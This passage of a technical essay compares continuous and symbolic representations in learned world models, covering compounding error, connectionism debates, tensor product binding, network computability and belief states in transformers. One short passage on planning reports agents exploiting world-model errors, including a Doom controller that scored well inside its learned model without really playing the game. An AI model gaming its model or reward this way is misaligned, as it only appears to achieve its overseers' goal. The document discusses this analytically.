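# Expressiveness and interpretability of continuous and symbolic representations in learned world models

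## World models and two ways of representing a state

A world model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state or the next observation. For example, a robot can use one to predict where a cup will end up if its arm pushes it, and a chess program can use one to work out the board after a move. Such a model lets an agent try actions out before it performs them, which is especially useful when real trials are slow, expensive or dangerous. The agent can also take on a new goal without relearning how its surroundings respond to actions, as Oh (2026) points out in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*.

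A continuous representation holds the state as real-valued numbers that can vary by any small amount, as neural networks usually do. A symbolic representation holds it as discrete, named variables and combines them using explicit rules, as in an ordinary program or a set of logical rules. Each symbol is either fully present or absent. People have argued about the merits of the two for about forty years, originally in debates about the human mind.

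### The parts of a world model

Oh splits a typical neural world model into four functions. An encoder compresses the observation $x_t$, say a camera image, into a short vector $z_t$. A recurrent update computes a memory vector $h_t$ from the previous memory, the previous $z$ and the previous action, so the model can track things the current image does not show. A latent dynamics function predicts $z_t$ from $h_t$ alone, usually as a probability distribution, because more than one outcome may be possible. A decoder converts the vectors into a predicted observation.

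The vectors $h$ and $z$ together make up the latent state, the internal state that a neural world model learns and to which nobody assigned a meaning in advance. The recurrent update and the latent dynamics together are the transition function, the part that maps a state and an action to the next state. When the model runs without any new observations, the guessed $z$ simply takes the place of the encoded one and the loop goes round again. The resulting chain of predictions, each fed back as the next input, is a rollout. (Oh keeps the word "trajectory" for a sequence that really happened.)

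A planner can choose actions by running one rollout for each candidate sequence of actions and picking the sequence with the best predicted outcome. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) instead trains a controller inside the model. One network compresses video frames into vectors, and a second predicts the next vector from the current one, the action and its own memory. A small linear controller then chooses actions from the current vector and the second network's memory.

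A symbolic world model has the same parts, but its encoder must output symbols. Linking raw observations, such as pixels, to the symbols that describe them is called grounding. It takes almost no work when the state of a game already arrives as text, but it can be the hardest part of building the model when the input comes from a camera.

### One step of each kind: the counting task

A simple counting task illustrates the difference. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained networks on sequences made up of a start marker, N demonstration tokens, a trigger token, N response tokens and an end marker, with N ranging from 1 to 20. The networks learned only to predict the next token, and the data contained no labels for quantity. A trial was correct only if every response token and the end marker were right. To test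 generalization, the researchers kept the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 out of training.

They used three versions of the task. The Multi-Object version has three kinds of demonstration token, and the Single-Object version has one. The Same-Object version uses a single token for both demonstration and response, so only the trigger separates the two halves.

The task has a state and a function that updates it, which is all the comparison requires. The incoming token serves as the action, and the predicted next token as the observation. There is no agent, so "world model" is a slightly loose term for a solution to the task.

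The symbolic state consists of a count from 0 to 20 and a phase, either demonstration or response. That gives 42 possible states. Grant and colleagues call the obvious algorithm the Up-Down program:

```
if token is demonstration:  count = count + 1
if token is trigger:        phase = response
if token is response:       count = count - 1

if phase is response:
    if count is 0:  predict the end marker
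    otherwise:      predict a response token
```

If the state is (count 3, phase demonstration) and another demonstration token arrives, the next state is (count 4, phase demonstration). A reader can check this step by reading the first line.

A continuous counterpart needs only two units. In this example, which uses invented weights, each demonstration token adds (0.04, 0.03) to the state vector, the trigger adds (−0.3, 0.4), and each response token subtracts (0.04, 0.03). Starting from (0, 0), the state is (0.12, 0.09) after three demonstration tokens and (0.16, 0.12) after a fourth. The trigger then moves it to (−0.14, 0.52), and the first response token moves it to (−0.18, 0.49).

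Those last two numbers represent the count and the phase jointly, not one each. The count, now 3, is the distance the state has moved along the direction (0.04, 0.03), and the phase lies along a second direction at right angles to it. This is a distributed representation, a code in which each item is spread over many units and each unit helps represent many items. The vector (0.14, 0.105), halfway between the states for 3 and 4, is also a valid state for the network, although nothing in the program corresponds to it.

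A trained recurrent network works similarly on a larger scale. It computes $h_{t+1} = f(h_t, x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the incoming token and $f$ is learned in training. Its state $h$ might have 20 or 128 numbers, for example, instead of two, and the analyst is not given the two directions in advance.

### Three distinctions in one word

"Symbolic" and "neural" each combine several properties: whether the values are continuous or discrete, whether the code is local (one unit or variable per item) or distributed, and whether the model was learned in training or written by a person. These properties can vary independently.

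A program that simulates a car and stores its speed as 13.72 metres per second uses continuous values and a local code. DreamerV3, a neural world model, learns a latent state that includes discrete codes, so learned values need not be continuous. A distributed code can also be set by hand. In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton describe a tiny network in which four units represent the sight of a rose and four others its smell. They set the weight of each connection in proportion to the product of the activations of the two units it joins, and the sight pattern then reproduces the smell pattern. The network can also learn these weights by strengthening connections between units that are active together, and its representation is the same either way.

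| Model | Values | Code | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-Down program | discrete | local | hand-written |
| Car simulator with real-valued speed | continuous | local | hand-written |
| Count stored in five binary digits | discrete | distributed | hand-written |
| Rose network with weights set by hand | continuous | distributed | hand-written |
| Program that a language model writes to fit observed transitions | discrete | local | learned |
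| Recurrent network on the counting task | continuous | distributed | learned |

The binary digits belong here because each count is spread over five units and each unit helps represent many counts. For example, 20 is 10100 in binary. The first digit is on for every count from 16 to 20, and the last digit is on for every odd count. The fifth row describes a code world model, which is a world model whose transition function is a readable program.

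Blank, Meeden and Marshall (1992) listed more such properties in *Exploring the Symbolic/Subsymbolic Continuum* and concluded that most existing models fell between the symbolic and subsymbolic extremes. One example, BoltzCONS, stores Lisp-style trees in a network. Each tree is spread over many units and can be partly present, but the assignment of units to trees is fixed and arbitrary, as with ordinary symbols.

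The car simulator, a mixed case, is about as easy to read as the counting program, even though its speed can take any value. At least part of what makes a program readable must therefore come from its names and explicit rules, and discreteness must contribute less than one might think.

### Compounding error

A rollout feeds each predicted state back into the model, so a mistake at step 5 becomes part of the input to step 6. If the model gets each step wrong with probability $e$, independently of the other steps, and no later step corrects an earlier error, then a fraction of about $(1-e)^t$ of $t$-step rollouts stay exact. With a one-step error rate of 1%, 82% of rollouts would still be exact after 20 steps and 37% after 100. The longest sequence in the counting task takes 41 steps (20 demonstrations, the trigger, and 20 responses), and 66% of rollouts would stay exact throughout it at the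 same error rate.

Language models did much worse as text-game simulators. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024) tested GPT-4 and found a best score of 59.9% on transitions that change something in the game. At that rate, under 1% of rollouts are still correct after ten steps. On the same benchmark, *RLVR-World* (2025) trained a language model by reinforcement learning and reported 73.57% accuracy on steps where the state stays the same and 33.14% on steps where it changes. Neither result measures what the best models of 2026 can do, but the second shows that a single $e$ averages over easy and hard steps, while plans mostly concern the steps where something changes.

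The independence assumption fails badly for programs. Suppose a counting program has one faulty rule, which moves the count from 16 to 18. Over sequences of all lengths, it errs on 4 of every 210 demonstration steps, or 1.9%. The formula would predict that 68% of sequences with 20 demonstrations complete the demonstration phase without error, but none do, while every sequence with 16 or fewer is perfect. A wrong rule produces an error every time its condition is met, which is bad for the affected rollouts but makes the fault easy to find.

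For a continuous state, "exact" is the wrong standard, because a real-valued prediction is nearly always off by a little. What matters is how the error grows. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives the standard argument. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest error the model makes in one step, and let $L$ be the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. The error $e_k$ after $k$ steps (a distance now, no longer a probability) then obeys

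$$e_{k+1} \le L\,e_k + \epsilon ,$$

since the model stretches the error it inherits and adds a new one. Starting from zero, the error after $K$ steps is at most $\epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{K-1})$. If $L$ is above 1 this grows exponentially, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, draws the same lesson for long rollouts.

In the two-unit counter, neighbouring counts lie 0.05 apart, so an error above 0.025 along the count direction turns one count into another. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $L = 1$, the error bound after 20 steps is 0.02, so the count is still safe. With $L = 1.1$ the bound is 0.057, which no longer guarantees the right count, though the actual error may be smaller. An $L$ below 1 would shrink old errors, but it would also move the counts 3 and 4 closer together at each step until they became indistinguishable. A continuous counter can avoid both problems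 by pulling every state towards the nearest of 42 well-separated points, which then act much like discrete symbols.

The same contrast appears in work on compressing world models. *WM-Quant* (2026) studies quantization, which stores a network's numbers in very few bits and so adds a small error at every step. A language model ends each step by choosing one token from a list. Even a considerable error can leave that choice unchanged, in which case effectively none of it passes to the next step. World models such as LeWorldModel predict the next latent vector and feed it straight back in, so the error carries over.

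But resetting helps only while errors are small. Once a disturbance flips a token, the rollout continues from a state that is wrong by a whole symbol. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of language-based world models also falls substantially as rollouts lengthen.

A planner makes errors in the model more harmful, because it searches for actions with high predicted value and an error can make a bad action look valuable. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes planners that assign high value to action sequences that could never succeed in the real environment, and judges that no known remedy removes the problem. Ha and Schmidhuber encountered it early, when they trained a controller entirely inside a learned model of the video game Doom. The controller scored well inside the model, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) lists this as an example of agents exploiting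 the quirks of a network instead of playing the game.

### The dispute of the 1980s and its return

The debate over the two kinds of representation began in cognitive science. Rumelhart and McClelland's *Parallel distributed processing* (1986), a two-volume statement of connectionism, proposed that cognition arises from many simple units that excite and inhibit one another. In the opening chapter, McClelland and colleagues argue that a network learns by adjusting its connection strengths until it acts as though it knew the rules, and they reject the idea that learning means formulating explicit rules. On this account, symbolic descriptions of the mind approximate what the units do, sometimes closely.

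Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, turned this into a precise hypothesis about intuition, by which he meant practically all skilled performance other than conscious rule-following. The hypothesis is that the state of the intuitive processor is a vector of numbers, one per unit, which changes according to a differential equation. Concepts such as "cup" are patterns over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. He therefore argued that a complete, formal and precise account generally exists only at the level of the units, and that a description in terms of concepts will be incomplete, informal or approximate.

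Smolensky argued that when a computer simulates such a network, the symbols in the simulation stand for activation values and connection strengths, not for cups. This was his answer to the objection that any such network has a symbolic account because a computer can simulate it. The two camps disagree about whether a full account can use the concepts in which people describe the task, and the ability of each kind of machine to imitate the other does not affect that question. Similarly, having source code written in symbols does not make a neural network a symbolic world model.

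In the same year, Fodor and Pylyshyn replied in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* with the argument from systematicity. Someone who has memorized a phrase book might know "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John", whereas a speaker of the language who understands one always understands the other. They argued that this is because the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. If a network has one unit for John-as-lover and another for John-as-beloved, nothing in its design connects the two, so the capacity for both thoughts is a coincidence. The analogous requirement for a world model is that a transition function that can handle block A on block B should also handle B on A.

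Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could be built to manipulate structured symbols, but they said such a network would merely implement the classical theory, and the interesting description would be the symbolic one. Connectionists therefore had to show that a network could be systematic without merely implementing a classical system. Smolensky tried to do this with tensor product representations, which bind parts to roles by multiplying vectors. Jordan Pollack's RAAM, a network that packs trees of any shape into fixed-length vectors, was another attempt. Blank and colleagues presented RAAM as a direct counterexample to the claim that networks lack useful compositional structure.

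*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) argues that modern networks now combine known elements, produce new structures and learn from few examples about as well as people do on the same tests, so these abilities no longer show that the mind relies on symbolic representations. For instance, about 67% of the sentences that the language model GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure found nowhere in its training data. Networks still fall short of people in some ways, since a misspelling or a change of capitalization can alter what a language model does.

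They propose that symbolic systems describe the problem a mind or a network has to solve, while neural networks describe the process that solves it. They point out that the successful networks learned from data generated by symbolic systems, such as natural languages and programming languages. On this view, symbols are important to the theory but need not exist as separate items inside the machine.

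This settlement is plausible, but most of the evidence for it is behavioural, and behaviour cannot show how a model computes its outputs (its internal solution). Griffiths and colleagues concede this, allowing that a network might turn out to implement a traditional symbolic system or to work in a wholly different way, though they expect the truth to lie somewhere in between. For learned world models, the main dispute is over the claim that a continuous representation can realise a given input-output behaviour through more internal solutions than a symbolic one can, including graded solutions that no short program matches. The claim is also that a symbolic world model is easier for a person to read, edit and check.

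## Expressiveness: what each kind of representation can compute, and at what cost

The claim that continuous representations are more expressive than symbolic ones could mean three things. Continuous models might compute functions that no symbolic model can, compute the same functions with less memory or in fewer steps, or have more internal ways to compute a single function. Theorems about computing power bear only on the first two, so the third would remain an open question even if both kinds of model computed the same functions with the same memory and number of steps.

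A program can store numbers, so it can hold a continuous state to any finite precision. It is less obvious that a vector can hold a structure made of symbols, but any reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn depends on this.

### How a vector holds a structure of symbols

Suppose a world has two rooms, with a key in the left room and a lamp in the right room. If we represent this state by adding the word vectors for key, lamp, left and right, the sum stays the same when the key and the lamp swap rooms, because addition ignores order. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same vector for the same reason. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

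Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, solved it by multiplying before adding. He treats a structure as a set of roles (here the rooms), each with a filler (here the object in that room). If $f_i$ is the vector for a filler and $r_i$ the vector for its role, the tensor product representation of the whole structure is

$$S = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i ,$$

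where $f \otimes r$ is the table of all products of an entry of $f$ with an entry of $r$. Let the key be (1, 2), the lamp (3, 1), the left room (1, 1) and the right room (1, −1). Then

$$\text{key}\otimes\text{left}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix},\quad \text{lamp}\otimes\text{right}=\begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad S=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In a network, these would be four units with activations 4, −2, 3 and 1, and no unit would represent only the key or only the left room. If the objects swap rooms, the activations become 4, 2, 3 and −1, so the two worlds now have different codes.

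We can find what is in the left room by multiplying each row of $S$ entry by entry with the vector (0.5, 0.5) and adding up the products. The first row gives 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the second gives 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 2. The result, (1, 2), is the key. This works because (0.5, 0.5) gives 1 when multiplied in this way with the left room's vector and 0 with the right room's, so the lamp adds nothing to the result. The vector (0.5, −0.5) recovers the lamp. Smolensky calls this operation unbinding and proves that it is exact if each role has at most one filler and the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

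He also analyses a method that needs less computation because it uses the role vector itself instead of computing an unbinding vector. If the role vectors overlap, retrieving one filler also returns part of the other. For example, with left at (1, 0) and right at (0.6, 0.8), retrieving the left room's filler gives the key vector plus 0.6 times the lamp vector, or (2.8, 2.6), which matches neither object.

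Retrieving objects exactly from a vector representation requires linearly independent role vectors, and this takes more memory than a symbolic program does. Fifty such vectors need at least fifty entries each, so if each of fifty rooms is a role and object vectors have length 100, storing the object in each room takes a table of 5,000 numbers. A program with fifty variables, each naming one of 1,000 objects, needs about 500 bits to store their values. A network can also represent more roles than its role vectors have entries, but its answers then get gradually worse instead of failing all at once.

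The ordinary layout of a program's memory is a special case. If left is (1, 0) and right is (0, 1), the first column of the table is the key's vector and the second is the lamp's, like two named variables. Smolensky notes that networks using the plain layout and the mixed one behave identically if all their operations on the state are linear, although damage and learning affect them differently. With nonlinear units, the two are no longer equivalent. McCoy and colleagues report that the vectors inside many trained networks come close to the form of such a table.

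Vectors also have states in between symbol structures, which a program of this sort lacks. These states can carry extra information, but whether they carry the right information depends on the code. Suppose we represent uncertainty by averaging the codes of the worlds we consider possible. If the two objects are certainly in different rooms, but a coin toss decides which is where, the average of the two codes above is the table with rows (4, 0) and (3, 0). If both objects are instead in the same room and the coin decides which room, the two codes are (4, 4; 3, 3) and (4, −4; 3, −3), with a semicolon between rows, and their average is again (4, 0; 3, 0). The average is therefore the same whether or not the key and the lamp are together. Smolensky describes the same confusion for letter pairs, where the sum of the codes for "ab" and "cd" equals the sum for "ad" and "cb", and he shows that a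 different choice of roles avoids it.

### Which functions each kind can compute

The best-known result about what neural networks can compute is universal approximation. Cybenko proved in 1989 that a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded cube as closely as one likes, given enough units. The theorem does not bound the number of units a given function requires, and it does not guarantee that training will find suitable weights.

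Universal approximation gives networks no advantage in the range of functions they can approximate, because lookup tables have the same property. Suppose a function on the interval from 0 to 1 never changes faster than its input. A table that divides the interval into 100 equal cells and stores the function's value at the middle of each is never wrong by more than 0.005. With ten inputs, the same grid would have $10^{20}$ cells, which is impractical. Networks often need far fewer parameters than that for functions with some regularity, but universal approximation by itself does not establish this advantage in size.

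A transition function runs over and over, so memory matters too. Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, studied recurrent networks with a fixed number of units, each of which updates by

$$x_i(t+1) = \sigma\Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j(t) + \sum_j b_{ij}\,u_j(t) + c_i\Big),$$

where $u$ is the input and $\sigma$ clips its argument to the range from 0 to 1. If every unit can only be 0 or 1, such a network is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them. If the activations can take values in between and all the weights are fractions, it can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. Two years earlier, Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets*, had shown that about 1,000 units suffice for a universal machine.

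The unlimited memory comes from the digits of a single number. To push a 0 onto a stack, a unit replaces its value $g$ with $g/4 + 1/4$, and to push a 1 it replaces $g$ with $g/4 + 3/4$. Starting from $g = 0$, pushing 0, 1 and 0 gives 0.25, then 0.8125, then 0.453125. The top of the stack is a 1 if the number is at least 0.75 and a 0 if it is between 0.25 and 0.5. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting 1 removes the top 0 and restores 0.8125. Two such stacks can simulate a Turing machine's tape.

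With fractions for weights, then, networks and programs compute the same functions. Mathematically, continuous values can compute more functions if even one weight is irrational. That weight's infinitely many digits can contain a separate circuit for every possible input length, and the network reads off the circuit it needs. Such a network can answer some yes-or-no questions that no program can answer, and given exponential time it can answer every yes-or-no question about strings of symbols.

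But all the additional power comes from the weight. Someone would have to supply a number that already encodes the answers, and for questions that no program can answer, no procedure could write that number down. Siegelmann and Sontag compare their weights to physical constants such as friction, and say that a fraction would produce the same qualitative behaviour over any finite stretch of time. Since every rollout is finite, I would almost entirely disregard this theorem when comparing world models.

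### Finite precision and noise

Real networks store each number in a fixed number of bits. In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) calculate that the stack above, stored in a 32-bit number, runs out of room after roughly 15 pushes. They also doubt that ordinary training would find such a delicate construction. They therefore asked what recurrent networks can compute with finite precision and one update per input symbol.

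Whether a recurrent network can count depends on its type. An LSTM, which has a separate memory cell, can add 1 to the cell or subtract 1 from it at each step, so it can count. A GRU, a similar design with fewer parts, computes each new value as a weighted average of the old value and a number between −1 and 1, so its values stay in that range and it cannot keep counting upwards.

Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU on strings of up to 100 a's followed by the same number of b's, which is close to the counting task of Grant and colleagues. The LSTM handled strings with up to 256 of each letter, whereas the GRU accepted strings with one b too many once there were more than 38 a's. Even the LSTM's counter was imprecise, unlike an integer variable in a program. A network might, for instance, add 0.99 for each a and subtract only 0.98 for each b, which would leave its count off by half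 a unit after 50 of each.

No machine with finite precision can count forever. If a network's state consists of $d$ numbers with $p$ bits each, it has at most $2^{pd}$ states and is a finite automaton. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves the converse for simple networks, that they can simulate any finite automaton, so the two can compute exactly the same things. In practice the limit is high, since a 32-bit floating-point number can count in ones to about 16.8 million.

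The number of units needed for this equivalence depends heavily on how the network encodes states. The 2019 proof uses one hidden unit for each pair of a state and an input symbol. The counting task has 42 states and five kinds of token, so it would need 210 units under this scheme, although two units with graded values are enough. The gap is similar for nested brackets. With three kinds of bracket and at most five levels of nesting, there are 364 possible combinations of open brackets, but ten bits can store any of them, using two bits per level and the unused fourth value to mark an empty level. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020) proves that recurrent networks with fixed precision can also do this with about the minimum memory. The saving comes from spreading each combination over several units, which works as well with binary digits as with real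 numbers.

Noise limits continuous states even if their precision is unlimited. In the stack example, the symbol six places down shifts the number by only about 0.0005, so an error of 0.001 makes that symbol unreadable. *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations* (Maass and Orponen, 1998) proved that arbitrarily small amounts of analog noise reduce such machines to the power of finite automata. Siegelmann and Sontag had said that small enough errors do not disturb their networks, which is compatible with this result if "small enough" depends on how long the computation lasts.

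Gaussian noise is worse because it occasionally produces errors of any size. Maass and Sontag showed that a network with this noise cannot even recognize whether a string of 0s and 1s begins with a 0. For example, if the network stores the first symbol and noise flips it with a probability of 0.1% at each step, the stored symbol is right only 57% of the time after 1,000 steps, and with longer strings it approaches a coin toss. Maass and Orponen's model also covers digital computers, since they are physical devices too. They stay reliable for longer because they keep pushing each value back to 0 or 1 before errors can accumulate.

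*Attractive and In-Discrete* (Eliasmith, 2001) used the same idea against philosophers and cognitive scientists who thought that continuity was essential to the mind. Paul Churchland had argued that digital machines are limited because they can only approximate functions of real numbers. Eliasmith replied that neurons are noisy and transmit only about 3 to 7 bits per spike, enough to distinguish 8 to 128 values. A suitable discrete machine can therefore approximate functions of real numbers as well as a brain can, and the brain's signals can be described equally well as continuous and noisy or as discrete.

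This argument applies even more directly to neural world models because they run on digital hardware. It shows that continuity itself does not let a representation compute additional functions. But it does not rule out an advantage from graded values, because a variable with 128 levels can represent "probably", which a symbol that is either present or absent cannot.

### A door, a sensor and a graded belief

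Suppose a robot must estimate whether a door is open. Its sensor is right 80% of the time, whether the door is open or closed, and it starts with even odds. Each "open" reading multiplies the odds that the door is open by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each "closed" reading divides them by 4. After two "open" readings, the odds are 16 to 1, so the robot's belief (the probability it assigns to the door being open) is 16/17, or about 0.94. If the next reading is "closed", the odds fall to 4 to 1 and the belief falls to 0.80.

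A state with a single all-or-none symbol would record "open" in both cases and lose the difference between them. This affects predictions, because the next reading will be "open" with probability 76% in the first case and 68% in the second. It can also affect actions, since a robot that should drive through only at 90% confidence would go in the first case and wait in the second.

But a program can store 0.94 in a variable called `belief_open` instead of using a single all-or-none symbol. If the door never moves, the program only needs to store an integer $n$, the number of "open" readings minus the number of "closed" readings, and can compute the exact belief as $4^n/(1+4^n)$. Here $n$ is 2 in the first case and 1 in the second. The example therefore shows that rounding beliefs to yes or no loses information, not that beliefs need a continuous representation.

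The tally stops working if the door can move. Suppose it switches between open and closed with a probability of 10% before each reading. The program is now:

```
belief = 0.9 * belief + 0.1 * (1 - belief)
odds = belief / (1 - belief)
if reading is open:    odds = odds * 4
if reading is closed:  odds = odds / 4
belief = odds / (1 + odds)
```

The belief is 0.42 after "open, closed" and 0.58 after "closed, open", because the later reading is more up to date, but the tally is 0 in both cases. The number of possible beliefs keeps growing as the sequence of readings gets longer, so no finite tally can be exact.

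A discrete approximation can still be very good. The first line of the program pulls the belief towards 0.5, which shrinks old errors. In log odds, an error shrinks to at most 0.8 of its size at each step, so the bound on compounding error applies with $L = 0.8$. Rounding the log odds to the nearest multiple of 0.02 adds an error of at most 0.01 per step, and the total never exceeds 0.05. This keeps the belief within about 0.013 of the truth indefinitely, using about 360 levels. The continuous and discrete representations therefore differ here in size, since the first needs one number and the second needs a table of about 360 states. The five-line program that uses the single number is also easy to read.

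### Belief states inside transformers

Researchers call the robot's belief a belief state. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as any summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the entire past does. For the door, one number is such a summary.

The general case is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible token at each move. Let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that the process emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$, given that it is in state $i$. If the row vector $\eta$ lists the observer's probabilities for the hidden states, the update after seeing $x$ is

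$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}} ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. For the door that never moves, the matrix for "open" has 0.8 and 0.2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and it turns (0.5, 0.5) into (0.8, 0.2).

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers, the networks behind most language models, learn such beliefs when trained only to predict the next token. One of the processes it used, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that can arise in Mess3 form an infinitely detailed fractal in that triangle. The researchers trained a transformer on Mess3 and recorded its activations in the residual stream, the running vector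 of 64 numbers that each layer reads and adds to. When they fitted a linear map from these activations to the correct beliefs, the fractal appeared in the map's output.

A flexible enough map might produce a fractal from anything, so Shai and colleagues ran controls. They fitted the map on 20% of the data and found that it worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs, so that each activation was paired with the wrong one, the map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle.

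Their other process repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third bit that indicates whether the two differ. The first bit does not help predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third, so a network that tracked only what it needed for the next token could ignore the first bit for a step. An observer who does not know where the cycle begins can have 36 different beliefs. Distances between the network's states matched the distances between these beliefs closely ($R^2 = 0.95$) and the distances between next-token predictions much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$). The transformer was therefore keeping information for later predictions. A program could list the 36 beliefs, but it could not list those for Mess3, because there are infinitely many.

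A good linear fit is weak evidence that a network has learned to track beliefs, because the fit can be good even before training. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), which studies processes made of interacting agents, found that a linear map could recover the beliefs with an $R^2$ of at least 0.83 before training and at least 0.998 afterwards. Even an untrained transformer mixes recent tokens into its activations, and those tokens determine much of the belief. The improvement during training therefore matters more than the final $R^2$. The paper also reports that replacing the belief inside the network changes the network's output, which is stronger evidence that it tracks beliefs.

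Another check is whether a network's activations match the full belief better than they match a simpler summary based on a fixed number of recent tokens. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) tests this on processes whose most compact description uses the mathematics of quantum states instead of ordinary probabilities over hidden states, though the networks themselves run on ordinary computers. The activations of both transformers and LSTMs matched the compact description better than they matched the summary of recent tokens.

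A transformer processes all the tokens in parallel, so it does not compute the belief by applying the update one token at a time. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that attention carries out a partial, parallel version of the update. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gives a construction in which a transformer approximates $t$ updates with a number of layers proportional to $\log t$. The transformer combines neighbouring updates in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, so 1,024 updates take ten rounds. A program on parallel hardware could use the same method.

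A belief about many things at once can require a huge number of probabilities. Ten doors have 1,024 combinations of open and closed, and a full belief assigns a probability to each. If the doors are independent, ten probabilities are enough, one for each door. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues that large language models are under extreme pressure to split their world models into parts in this way, because their vectors would otherwise be far too small. The shorter description is exact only when the parts are independent given what the observer has seen. Separate beliefs about the key and the lamp would lose the fact that they are together, just as the averaged vector did. A symbolic model that stores ten named probabilities is just as compact, and it also loses any dependence between the doors.

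The evidence from models trained on ordinary text is weaker. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of features arranged in a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalents and found 13 candidates. It calls the evidence preliminary because features can form such a shape even if positions within it don't predict anything. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) instead prompts language models with sequences from known hidden Markov models, so the correct beliefs are available for comparison.

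### Searching a graph with one vector

The clearest claim that continuous states save steps concerns graph reachability. The task is to identify which of two candidate goals can be reached from a starting point, given a list of one-way links between points. A planner solves a similar problem when it works out which states a sequence of actions could reach.

A language model usually reasons by writing out intermediate discrete tokens. In a continuous chain of thought, the model instead feeds its last internal vector back in as the next input, without writing a token. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a two-layer transformer can use this method to determine whether one point in a directed graph can be reached from another. It needs $D$ continuous steps, where $D$ is the graph's diameter, the largest number of links on any shortest path. With discrete tokens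 and a fixed number of layers, the best known result needs on the order of $n^2$ steps for $n$ points. For a graph with 100 points and a diameter of 10, that is roughly 10,000 discrete steps, compared with 10 continuous ones.

In the construction, each vector is a scaled sum of the codes for all the points reached so far. At each step, attention finds every link that starts at a point in the sum and adds the code for the point at the other end. Suppose the links are A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and E→F. The vector starts as the code for A. It includes B and C after one step, D and E after two, and F after three. A chain of single tokens can follow only one link from A at a time. If it goes through B, it reaches a dead end at D and has to back up.

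The theorem requires that the input not exceed a fixed maximum length, that the model take at least as many steps as the diameter, and that the vector's length grow in proportion to the vocabulary, which includes a name for every point. It proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, although Zhu and colleagues did find similar sums in models they trained. The $n^2$ figure comes from the best known method for discrete tokens, and nobody has shown that a better one is impossible, so the size of the gap is unproven.

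The comparison is also between a wide vector and a narrow stream of tokens. A token naming one of 100 points carries less than 7 bits, while the vector has at least 100 entries. A program with 100 bits, one per point, can run the same search in the same $D$ rounds by switching on the bit for every point linked to one that is already on. On/off bits are enough because the sum in the theorem only records which points belong to the set. The proven saving therefore comes from holding many possibilities in the state at once, which a symbolic world model can also do if it has enough variables.

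## Different internal solutions behind the same behaviour

The third sense in which continuous models might be more expressive concerns one fixed behaviour and the number of ways to produce it. Let $f_\theta$ be the function a model computes when its parameters are $\theta$ (for a network, all its weights). Let $X$ be a set of inputs and $y(x)$ the required output for input $x$. The solution set is

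$$S(X)=\{\theta : f_\theta(x)=y(x)\ \text{for every } x \text{ in } X\}.$$

If the outputs are real numbers, a small tolerance replaces exact equality. (Statisticians use the name Rashomon set for a similar collection, that of all models with nearly the best accuracy.)

Adding inputs to $X$ can only remove solutions. For example, networks that agree on counts up to 20 may disagree at 30. A stricter definition of output also removes solutions. Suppose two networks always choose the same next token, but one gives it a probability of 60% and the other 99%. They solve the same task if the output is the chosen token, but not if the output is the full list of probabilities.

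### Relabelling and different algorithms

Many members of a solution set differ only trivially. Swapping two hidden units of a network, together with all their connections, changes $\theta$ but not the function. A layer of 128 units has about $4\times10^{215}$ orderings, and each gives a copy of the same solution. Rotating a vector inside the network also leaves the function unchanged if the weights applied to it undo the rotation. Nonlinear units usually break this equivalence, as they do for Smolensky's plain and mixed layouts.

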